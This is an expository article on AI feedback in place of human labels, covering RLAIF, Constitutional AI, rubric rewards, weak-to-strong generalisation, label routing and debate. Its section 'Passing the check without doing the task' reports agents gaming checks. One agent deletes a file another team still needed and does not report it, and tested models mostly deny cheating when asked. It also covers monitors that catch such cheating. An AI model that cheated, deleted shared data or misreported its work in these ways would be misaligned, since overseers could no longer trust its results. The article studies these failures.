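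The order of the summaries affects the answer, so the researchers ask the AI labeller twice, once in each order. Suppose summary A gets 70% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. Averaging these to 55% cancels out any constant preference for the first position. The reward model then trains towards 55%, which is a reward difference of only 0.2 in the Bradley-Terry formula, whereas a person's plain vote for A would keep pushing the difference up.

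When shown each pair of summaries in both orders, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. In these cases, the largest model mostly chose the first summary and the smallest mostly chose the second. The averaged label for such a pair depends on which of the two contradictory choices the model made with more confidence. Averaging removes the bias toward one position, but it doesn't make a model a good judge if it chooses mostly by position.

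### Constitutional AI and the first direct comparison

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used AI feedback to train a chatbot to be harmless. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten principles in plain language and trained the chatbot in two stages.

In the first stage, Constitutional AI took an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the assistant recommended an app. It then criticised its own answer under one of a set of written principles and rewrote it, several times over, and a new model was trained on the final versions. In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model picked the better one under a principle. A reward model learned about harm from these AI labels, but still learned about helpfulness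 from human labels.

Earlier projects typically used tens of thousands of human labels. If an AI model labels the data using written principles, developers who change their minds about what counts as harmful can rewrite a sentence in the principles and run the labelling again. With human labels, people would have to rate the data again.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to one trained on human labels about harm, but part of that advantage may come from a change in the instructions. The earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and the model trained on their labels learned to give them. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers who compared the finished models to prefer the less evasive answer when both were equally harmless.

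*RLAIF* stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lee and colleagues tested it against RLHF on the same tasks, with people judging the trained policies:

| Result, according to human raters | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting policy's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting policy: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

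Raters who compared the two trained policies side by side were evenly split, both on summaries and on helpful replies. Both policies had learned to write longer summaries than the starting policy. Correcting for length lowers the first row of the table to 59% and 61%, so the benefit of training is smaller, but the two kinds of label still perform about equally.

The researchers estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents at GPT-4's 2023 list price. For each label, the model makes two passes, each time reading about 830 tokens (word pieces) at 3 cents per thousand and writing 61 at 6 cents per thousand, which comes to 2 × (2.49 + 0.37) = 5.7 cents. A human label cost 67 cents, based on 304 words of reading at Google's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words. An ordinary rater's label therefore cost about 11 times as much as an AI label, and the $180 expert label worked out earlier would cost 3,000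 times as much.

At such prices, a project can do without the reward model. In a second experiment, the judge scored every response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries 60% of the time to those of a policy trained through a reward model, where both used the same small judge. The researchers think one reason is that scoring the current responses directly avoids the problem of a reward model becoming outdated as the policy changes.

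### Who uses AI labels now

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models on about 3 million human preference labels, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). Developers of open models have since moved largely to AI judgements. Melikidze and colleagues describe the usual method, in which several models answer each prompt, a judge model scores or ranks the answers, and a better and a worse answer become a training pair. Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, both described in 2025 reports, were trained on such pairs. The developers of Olmo 3 also left out the judge model and assumed that a large model's answer is better than a small model's.

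Companies with more money still buy human judgements, as Mercor's revenue shows. In 2025 Anthropic had what Wen and colleagues call production-grade human labels for training its reward models. Melikidze and colleagues, who used an AI judge throughout, say they don't aim to fully replace human preferences.

### Writing the standard down once

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for grading a response. It applies more widely than a human label, which covers one pair of answers, but less widely than a principle in a constitution, which covers every answer the policy gives. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) recounts that teachers used rubrics long before AI developers did. In the most detailed rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question, so a grader decides whether the response does something, not how well it does it.

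Physicians wrote criteria for each of the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), GPT-4 decides separately whether a response meets each criterion, and the score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible. If a rubric has three positive criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points and a fault worth −8, a response that meets the first two and has the fault scores (10 + 6 − 8) / 20 = 40%. The average over all conversations can't fall below zero, although the score for a single conversation can.

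Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training signal. With w_j as the weight of criterion j, and c_j as 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

A *verifiable reward* is the simplest case, with one criterion that a computer can check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or a program passes its tests. It needs no judge, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that it works only where somebody knows the right answer.

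The weights in a rubric need to be chosen carefully. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria for avoiding pitfalls 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each type, a medical answer that fails the pitfall criterion because it contains misinformation, but meets the other three, still earns 2.0 / 2.9, or 69%, of the reward. In a second version of the method, which trained the best policies, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.

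### What reuse does to the price of an expert

Suppose a physician who earns $180 an hour needs 20 minutes to write the rubric for one prompt, at a cost of $60. Gunjal and colleagues had the policy write 16 responses each time it met a prompt. If training goes through the prompts P times, the cost per graded response is

60 / (16 × P) + g

where g is the cost of having a model apply the rubric, perhaps one cent.

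| Passes through the prompts | Responses per rubric | Physician's cost per response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $3.75 |
| 10 | 160 | 38 cents |
| 100 | 1,600 | 4 cents |

A physician who spent five minutes judging each response directly would cost $15 per response, regardless of the number of responses. Ten passes over 3,500 prompts would cost $8.4 million, compared with $210,000 for the rubrics and $5,600 for applying them. The same rubrics can also grade next year's model, whereas old comparisons describe answers that the new model no longer gives.

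The table somewhat overstates the benefit of reuse. A policy learns less from its hundredth attempt at a prompt than from its first, and each further attempt gives it another chance to find something the rubric doesn't cover.

Experts can't avoid this work by writing one general rubric either. Gunjal and colleagues tried grading every response against the same generic criteria, such as being concise and correct. The policy did worse than with a rubric for each prompt, because generic criteria leave out what a particular question requires.

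### Tests of rubric training

Models can write the rubrics too. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different sources of reward, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
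| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than the ones a model derived from a good answer. That suggests experts could write or approve one answer per prompt instead of writing criteria, which is probably quicker. Experts may still be needed, because the model's rubrics did almost four points worse without the reference answer. Those rubrics were only 0.3 points better than a judge with a reference answer and no rubric, although the paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than such a judge.

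In their main experiments, on about 20,000 medical prompts, training with rubrics raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% compared with training on a judge's overall score. GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the finished policies, which may have inflated the result, as may also have happened in Asghari and colleagues' experiment. In a parallel science experiment, tested on multiple-choice questions, the gain was 7%. The two figures come from different subjects and can't be compared directly, but the 7% is safer evidence because the multiple-choice questions have known answers.

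Rubrics also make AI judges more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether models of several sizes could tell a practitioner-approved answer from a deliberately worsened copy. Every model did better when given the rubric, and the smallest models improved the most. A project may therefore save money by using a smaller judge model, as well as saving on experts.

More recent work tries to make the fixed list of criteria more flexible. Chen and colleagues cite research in which fixed rubrics couldn't approximate complicated rewards well. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), the judge compares responses in pairs, using criteria that adapt to the pair and a general "meta-rubric" that governs its reasoning. The paper also describes projects in which the policy grades its own responses against the rubric, so no separate judge is needed.

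### Training without any human labels

Wen and colleagues went further and dropped both the human labels and the outside judge. They start from a pretrained language model, one that has learned from a large mass of text but has had no training on people's preferences. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization*, looks for a set of labels that fit together, by maximising

U = α × Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labels) − contradictions

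Here y_i is the label for example x_i, P is the probability the model gives that label after reading all the other labelled examples, and α is a constant. Take four claims: honesty is more harmless than lying, lying is more harmless than honesty, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and cheating on the tests is more harmless than writing correct code. If the first and third claims are labelled true and the other two false, the model can predict each label from the other three. If it gives each label a probability of 0.9, the sum of the logarithms is −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern and each has a probability of 0.5, the sum is −2.77.

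Calling all four claims true would also make every label easy to guess. The second term prevents this, because a claim and its reverse can't both be true.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the software starts by giving random labels to about eight examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises, and occasionally keeps it if U falls so that it can recover from a bad start.

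The researchers then trained Llama models on the labels. The models were 77.0% accurate at checking solutions to school mathematics problems and 90.9% accurate at spotting common misconceptions, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% after training on correct labels. They were 68.0% accurate at choosing the more helpful and harmless reply, compared with 65.5% after training on crowdworkers' labels.

They also labelled 5,000 comparisons this way with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant. On average the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, not from people.

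The method can only bring out standards of quality that the model has already learned. Wen and colleagues showed this with an invented user who likes poems that mention the sun. When they asked which of two poems was better, the labels matched the user's taste no more often than chance. A developer with an unusual requirement would have the same problem. The researchers say people would still have to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

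*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for why the approach works. Of the many possible sets of labels, the most coherent is the one with the shortest description for a model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Preferring short descriptions is a standard way to avoid fitting noise. The paper classes the whole training pipeline as semi-supervised, which seems right, since the knowledge behind the labels came from text that people wrote.

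### When the model's own answers mislead it

Self-made labels are riskier when the policy keeps producing new ones as it trains. A common method for mathematics is to let the policy answer a question several times, treat the most frequent answer as correct, and reward the attempts that gave it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that policies trained this way improve at first and then collapse. If the majority is wrong, training makes the wrong answer more frequent, so the next majority is more likely to be wrong. The accuracy of the self-made labels fell steadily before each collapse. When the researchers removed the wrong labels, training stayed stable.

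To deal with wrong labels, Wang and colleagues buy correct answers for a carefully chosen fifth of the questions. The learning algorithm rescales the rewards for each question to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They measure how much a wrong label distorts training by the distance between the rescaled rewards computed from the correct answer and those computed from the majority answer.

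Suppose five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, two give the right one, and one gives something else. The distance is 5.3. If none of the eight is right, every attempt gets a reward of zero under the correct label, and the distance is only 2.8. A correct label is therefore most useful when the policy sometimes finds the right answer but gives a particular wrong answer more often.

Nobody can calculate this distance before buying the label, so their method, CARE, estimates it with two small classifiers. One predicts which majority answers are reliable, and CARE uses those for free. The other predicts the distance for the rest. CARE buys labels where the predicted distance is largest and drops the remaining questions. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

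| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% correct, chosen at random, plus majority answers | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% correct, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All correct | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between training on majority answers and training on fully correct labels. Correcting the labels of randomly chosen questions didn't help, because the wrong labels on the other questions still made the policy worse. Much of the benefit seems to come from discarding bad labels, since even the randomly chosen 20% of questions gave better results when the researchers trained on them alone.

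Two things limit the result. First, the researchers' target is the performance of the best version of the policy from any point in training, and a project would need extra correct answers to identify that version. Second, the labels are answers to mathematics problems, which are right or wrong. A psychologist's opinion of a counselling reply can't correct a majority vote as definitively.

### The argument for replacing people

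The case for AI feedback usually rests on three steps:

1. AI labels cost much less than human ones.
2. They agree with people's labels about as often as people agree with each other.
3. So they can stand in for human labels.

The first step holds for anything that takes a person more than a few seconds to read. It fails for the robot clips of 2017, where a human answer cost two cents in wages and an AI label would have cost six.

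The second step holds for some tasks and some models. Lee and colleagues found that their largest model agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, and they cite a rate of 73% to 77% between people. But the 78% covers only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, which are presumably easier, while the rate between people covers the dataset in general. Their smallest model agreed with people on 63% of summary pairs. The highest agreement for any model was 69% on helpful replies and 72% on harmless ones.

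The third step doesn't follow from the other two. If each person errs on 20% of pairs, independently of everyone else, two people agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An AI judge might also err on 20% of pairs, but always the same ones, where the worse answer happens to be longer. It would also agree with any one person 68% of the time, so we can't distinguish the judge from another person by its agreement rate.

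People's independent mistakes largely cancel out in training, but an AI judge's mistakes don't if it consistently prefers longer answers. A reward model trained on that judge's labels learns that longer is better, and the policy then writes longer and longer answers. A judge with a 20% error rate on the original answers may be wrong most of the time on these new ones.

Two experiments support the idea that the pattern of errors matters as much as their number. Wen and colleagues compared labels the model had generated itself with correct labels to which they had added random mistakes until both sets were equally accurate. The model's own labels gave substantially better results, probably because their mistakes were consistent with what the model had already learned. Lee and colleagues compared two reward models trained on AI labels. The one that predicted human preferences better (77.9% against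 74.2%) produced the worse policy, which won only 41% of direct comparisons.

Asking the same AI judge repeatedly doesn't bring the benefit of asking more people. When Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's ratings over 16 randomly varied explanations, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. They suspect that the random variation made the explanations worse.

Mistakes are harder to catch when the judge and the policy are the same model, because a mistake the model can't detect when writing will probably also escape it when judging. Training can still improve the model. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a model scored replies from an exact copy of itself, and people preferred the trained copy's replies to the original's 66% of the time. Judging is easier than doing for models, as it is for people. But this training can only remove faults that the model can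 detect.

Defenders of AI feedback can reply that people share blind spots too. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, and a policy learned to give them. A better reply is that people liked the trained policies equally well whether the labels came from people or AI. This is more direct evidence than the agreement rate, and it is fairly convincing for summaries and everyday conversation, but it doesn't extend to cases the raters couldn't judge. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. Liu and colleagues regard the effect of a judge's bias on later training as one of the key questions about the method. Researchers have begun to correct for such bias statistically with a small number of human labels.

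### Passing the check without doing the task

Automatic checks don't depend on opinion, but they are still open to reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it, yet a check that measures free space would give it full marks.

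The example comes from the security company Gray Swan, which began publishing such tests on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists more of the results:

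| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%.

Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five of the leading models it examined cheated on cybersecurity tasks without being prompted to, and most of them didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute counts it as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules forbid.

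A low cheating rate can still spoil the training signal when honest success is rare. Suppose a policy solves 10% of its tasks honestly and passes the check by cheating on another 4%. Then 4 of every 14 rewarded attempts, or 29%, reinforce cheating. If it honestly solves only 1% of harder tasks and still cheats on 4%, the share rises to 80%. Hard problems may therefore need human judgement even if an automatic check worked well on easy ones. These numbers are illustrative, and Gray Swan measured finished models on ordinary tasks, not policies in training. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

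Cheating rates differ almost eightyfold between models, and eightfold between two of Google's, so developers can evidently reduce cheating. One way to catch it is to have another AI model read the record of each attempt. The AI Security Institute used such a monitor and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how much cheating the monitor missed, the institute's staff needed examples that people had identified by hand, and they still treat their counts of cheating as lower bounds.

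## Combining a few expert labels with many cheap ones

A project that can't pay experts for every label can still pay them for some, and fill the rest of its training data with weak labels from crowdworkers or an AI model. If an expert label costs c_E and a weak one c_W, a label budget B pays for any mixture with

n_E × c_E + n_W × c_W = B

where n_E and n_W are the numbers of expert and weak labels. Giving up one expert label buys c_E / c_W weak ones, and the project wants the mixture that trains the best system.

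### The best mixture at each budget

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared mixtures of weak and expert labels on yes-or-no language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right. The weak labels came from a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the datasets' correct answers served as expert labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model first on the weak labels and then on a separate set of expert labels. Each expert label cost 1 unit and each weak label cost 0.1.

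Averaged over five tasks, the best purchase changed with the budget:

- **Up to 64 units, only weak labels.** The model could still learn a lot from more weak labels, so expert ones were a poor use of the money.
- **From 256 to 512 units, a mixture.** The model had learned most of what weak labels could teach it, but the budget didn't stretch to enough expert labels to train on those alone.
- **From 1,024 units, only expert labels.**

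At $180 per expert label, 64 units would be about $11,500 and 1,024 units about $184,000. Mallen and Belrose give exact accuracies for three of the tasks:

| Budget (units) | Accuracy | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Accuracy with uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% | 63% | 60% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 75% | 70% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | 77% | 79% |
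| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | 84% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 88% | 87% |

Weak labels make up a much smaller share of the spending than of the labels. With a budget of 257 units, making 90% of the labels weak means buying about 1,220 weak labels and 135 expert ones, so just over half of the money goes to experts. With 1,025 units, making 30% of the labels weak uses only 4% of the money, which is hardly different from buying expert labels alone.

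For uncertainty sampling, the researchers bought expert labels for the cases where the model's prediction was closest to 50% after training on weak labels. This raised accuracy by two points at a budget of 257 units and did not raise it at the other budgets. Accuracy varied by one or two points between runs, so the two-point gain may be chance. Putting two solved examples in each prompt helped more, raising accuracy by up to five points, though those examples had only weak labels.

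Larger models needed fewer expert labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, even 1,024 expert labels didn't reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, while 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with 10 labels, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepted, so there was no room for weak labels to improve the result. Mallen and Belrose warn that features of that service may have contributed to this score. If the trend is real, the three ranges begin at much lower budgets for today's models, at least on tasks like these.

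A pretrained model can already do most of what the tasks require, so training only has to bring out that knowledge. Training may need many more expert labels when the expert knows something the model doesn't. The experiments also left out text generation and reinforcement learning. The budgets exclude the 8,000 correct answers used to train the weak labeller, about twice the largest budget in the table.

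The price ratio between expert and weak labels also matters. Mallen and Belrose assumed a ratio of 10, but it can be 3,000 if the weak labels come from an AI model. At that ratio, money no longer limits the number of weak labels, but they may still do harm, as a policy's own majority answers did in Wang and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

### How a model can outdo its labeller

Weak labels are worth buying partly because a model trained on them can become more accurate than the labeller. According to Mallen and Belrose, Burns and colleagues showed this in 2023 for strong pretrained models trained on a weaker model's labels. This result is called *weak-to-strong generalisation*, and the model that learns is called the *student*.

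Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain the effect by splitting the labeller's mistakes in two. For a simple kind of student, with error measured as an average squared difference from the truth,

labeller's error = I + F

student's error = I + A

Here I is the part of the labeller's error that the student can reproduce, F is the part it can't reproduce and so filters out, and A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student does better than its labeller when F is larger than A. Random slips mostly belong to F because they follow no pattern, but a habit of preferring longer answers is easy to learn, so it belongs to I.

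In Li and Cai's example, the weak labellers have an average error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. One split that gives these figures is A = 2 in both situations, with I = 1 and F = 4 in the first and I = 4 and F = 1 in the second. A project that chose its labellers by accuracy alone could not tell the two situations apart.

Unlabelled data can't reveal the difference either. Li and Cai construct two cases in which every weak label is the same but the truth differs, and the labeller that helps the student in one case harms it in the other. Only correct labels can show which case is real, but it may not take many. The number needed to decide how much to trust each of m labellers depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, or four for five AI judges, however many features the student has. A project's first expert labels may therefore be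 more useful for choosing between cheap labellers than for training.

Li and Cai also prove that weak labels plus a few correct ones can beat any method that uses the correct ones alone. This happens when correct labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the task and the best combination of weak labellers approximates the correct labels well. These conditions resemble the middle range of budgets in the 2024 experiments. The proofs cover students such as a single trainable layer on top of a fixed network, but not a large model whose weights are all trained.

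Other recent papers also identify systematic mistakes as the main danger. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained on weak labels still perform worse than models trained on correct ones, and that confident wrong labels can ruin training when new cases differ from the old. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a model trained on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer however much data it gets, and adding a second biased source generally doesn't fix this. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that most studies assume clean data, while in practice the labeller and the unlabelled cases often have biases, such as those tied to demographic groups.

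### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Instead of training on weak labels and expert labels in turn, a project can have an AI model label everything and ask people to correct the labels most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison in the dataset, guided by written principles and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same comparisons. For each one, the software takes the reward of the response GPT-4o chose and subtracts the reward of the response it rejected.
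3. The software sorts the comparisons by this difference. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern of the other labels. A difference near or below zero means that it doesn't.
4. The software reverses the labels with the most negative differences, and people label the next ones up.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, with each one repeated several times, and on the AI labels that fit the pattern best. It leaves out the doubtful ones. The process then returns to step 2.

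The best results came from running these rounds on a quarter of the data and having the final reward model label all of it. The researchers used two existing datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of Reddit summaries, and took the human labels from them. They then trained policies with DPO and had another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare the results with the starting policy:

| Labels used for training | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
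|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random cases | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling doubtful cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In the two middle rows, people labelled 6% of the conversations and 7% of the summaries. For a dataset of 20,000 comparisons at $180 each, having people label 6% would cost $216,000, plus $1,200 for the AI labels, instead of $3.6 million for people to label them all. The researchers think their method beat all-human labels because it removes people's mistakes too. The result may also partly reflect an AI judge's bias towards policies trained on AI labels, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the policy trained only on GPT-4o's labels did worst.

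Most of the improvement came from applying the corrections to other cases. On the conversations, GPT-4o's labels agreed with people's 74.7% of the time, and the reward model trained on the corrected quarter reached 89.6%. Correcting 6% of the labels could directly account for at most 6 points of the 15-point gain.

The corrections only had this effect because the method gave them extra weight. A few expert labels have little influence when they are simply added to a much larger set of weak ones. When the researchers stopped repeating the human labels and kept the doubtful AI labels, five rounds raised accuracy on the conversations from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

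The accuracies are oddly high, though. Xu and colleagues' final reward model agreed with the human labels on 89.6% of Reddit summary pairs, but people agree with each other on only about three-quarters of such pairs. Those labels were probably more consistent than ordinary raters' answers, so a project with noisier raters may save less. The 6% and 7% figures exclude the human labels that the researchers used to compare settings.

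*CoAct* (2026) describes a similar division of labour during policy training. In each round, the current model writes several responses to each instruction, an acquisition function picks a fixed number of response pairs for an expert to label, and the model adds pairs it has labelled itself.

### How far AI labels reveal their own errors

Routing assumes that wrong AI labels look different from right ones. RLTHF looks for labels that conflict with the rest, rather than relying on GPT-4o to flag when it is unsure. This finds inconsistent mistakes, but it misses those the labeller makes consistently, because they don't conflict with the other labels. If the AI labeller nearly always picks the longer response, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the wrong labels will end up at the top of the sorted list, among those that nobody checks.

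Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a small sample from the top, less than 0.1% of the dataset. In a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, that is fewer than 40 labels. If 5% of the labels at the top were wrong, 40 checks would find two errors on average, which could easily be mistaken for isolated slips, and would find none 13% of the time. A team worried about consistent mistakes should have people check a larger random sample from the whole list, even though most of those labels will be right.

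A model's own confidence is a weaker guide. Mallen and Belrose's uncertainty sampling relied on it and gained at most two points. Asking a model directly may be worse, since most of the models that cheated in the AI Security Institute's tests didn't admit it. The best evidence for the premise comes from mathematics, where CARE's classifiers identified reliable majority answers well enough to improve training.

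### When a comparison is better value than a full answer

Human labels also come at different prices. A content moderator might investigate a post thoroughly and give it an exact risk score, or glance at two AI models' scores and say which is closer. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out how to divide a budget between the two kinds of label. Their method is called Preference-Calibrated Active Learning. If a comparison costs 1 and a full answer costs ρ, comparisons belong in the mixture when

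ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

Here e₁ is the information in a full answer, e₂ the information in a comparison, and e₃ the information in the AI scores alone, which are free. If a full answer adds 10 units of information to the AI scores and a comparison adds 2, comparisons are worth buying once a full answer costs more than five times as much as a comparison. Dong and colleagues prove that if full answers contain information that comparisons don't, the uncertainty of the result grows without limit as the share of full answers falls to zero, so they can't be left out entirely.

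The method estimates a statistic rather than training a model. Dong and colleagues used it to measure how words such as "maybe" relate to people's politeness scores for online requests. It gave a more precise estimate than spending the same budget on full answers alone. The best share of full answers depends on the prices and the budget, so the method has no fixed share to compare with RLTHF's 6%.

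The test makes the method look better than it would in practice, for two reasons. The method needed 1,000 requests with human scores to work out how to spend the budget, which doesn't include the cost of those scores. The researchers also calculated the comparisons from the human scores, so they were always consistent with the full answers, whereas a hurried moderator's comparisons sometimes wouldn't be.

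### Asking the expert about a single step

So far, the savings have come from asking experts fewer questions. AI can also help them answer each question faster, which lowers t in the formula for the cost of a label. In *debate*, which AI safety researchers proposed in 2018, two AI models argue about an answer until a person can settle the argument by judging one small point.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function, and the second disputes one call to a software library. A human judge then only has to check which version of the library is in use. If a full review takes an expert three hours at $170 an hour, it costs $510, while a two-minute check at the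 same rate costs $5.67.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that a debate can need only a constant number of human queries, however many steps the task has, if people always give the same answer to the same question. One debater carries out the task and writes down every step. The other accepts the result or names one step as wrong, and a person judges only that step. The honest debater needs little more computing than the task itself, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

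People's answers vary in practice, so the debater also has to predict how people would answer. Suppose a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because it predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the other debater objects, human raters judge the study, and the first debater wins if about 75% of them see the flaw. The number of human answers is then on the order of

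K²

where K measures how sensitive the final result is to people's answers. With K = 1, a shift of one percentage point in how people answer each question changes the probability of the final result by at most about one point. K can be as large as the number of steps, T, and the theorem promises a saving only if K is well below √T, or 1,000 for a task of a million steps.

A constant number of queries can still be large. The published protocol requires 192 × (150K)² × log 100 answers to the disputed question, which is about 20 million when K = 1. Even at two cents each, they would cost $400,000. The constants in this formula are convenient for the proof, but a few dozen answers would probably settle most real disputes.

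The theorems assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that a patient enough person could check the whole written argument. They allow for random variation in people's answers but not for people who are consistently wrong about some questions. Debate also makes each judgement shorter but doesn't reduce how many are needed. Each debate rewards the policy for one attempt at a task, so a project would still need many debates or a reward model trained on their outcomes.

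Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work in bits. For a computation with s elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂ s + 3

bits. The first term is the number of the disputed step, and the other three bits are the step's claimed result and its two inputs. That is 23 bits for about a million steps and 33 for about a billion. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters, and one bit may take a person a second or an afternoon to judge.

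### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate fails if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where the error is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges and reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often construct such an argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is impractical. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which to challenge.

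In *prover-estimator debate*, the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low and says which. The debate continues on that claim, and people judge only in the last round. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. A prover that doesn't know where the factors are can't reliably pick a range where this estimate is far off, so it gains almost nothing by lying.

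An honest prover wins only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims have little effect on the main one. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a majority still does even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the main conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. In the drug example, ρ is 4. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

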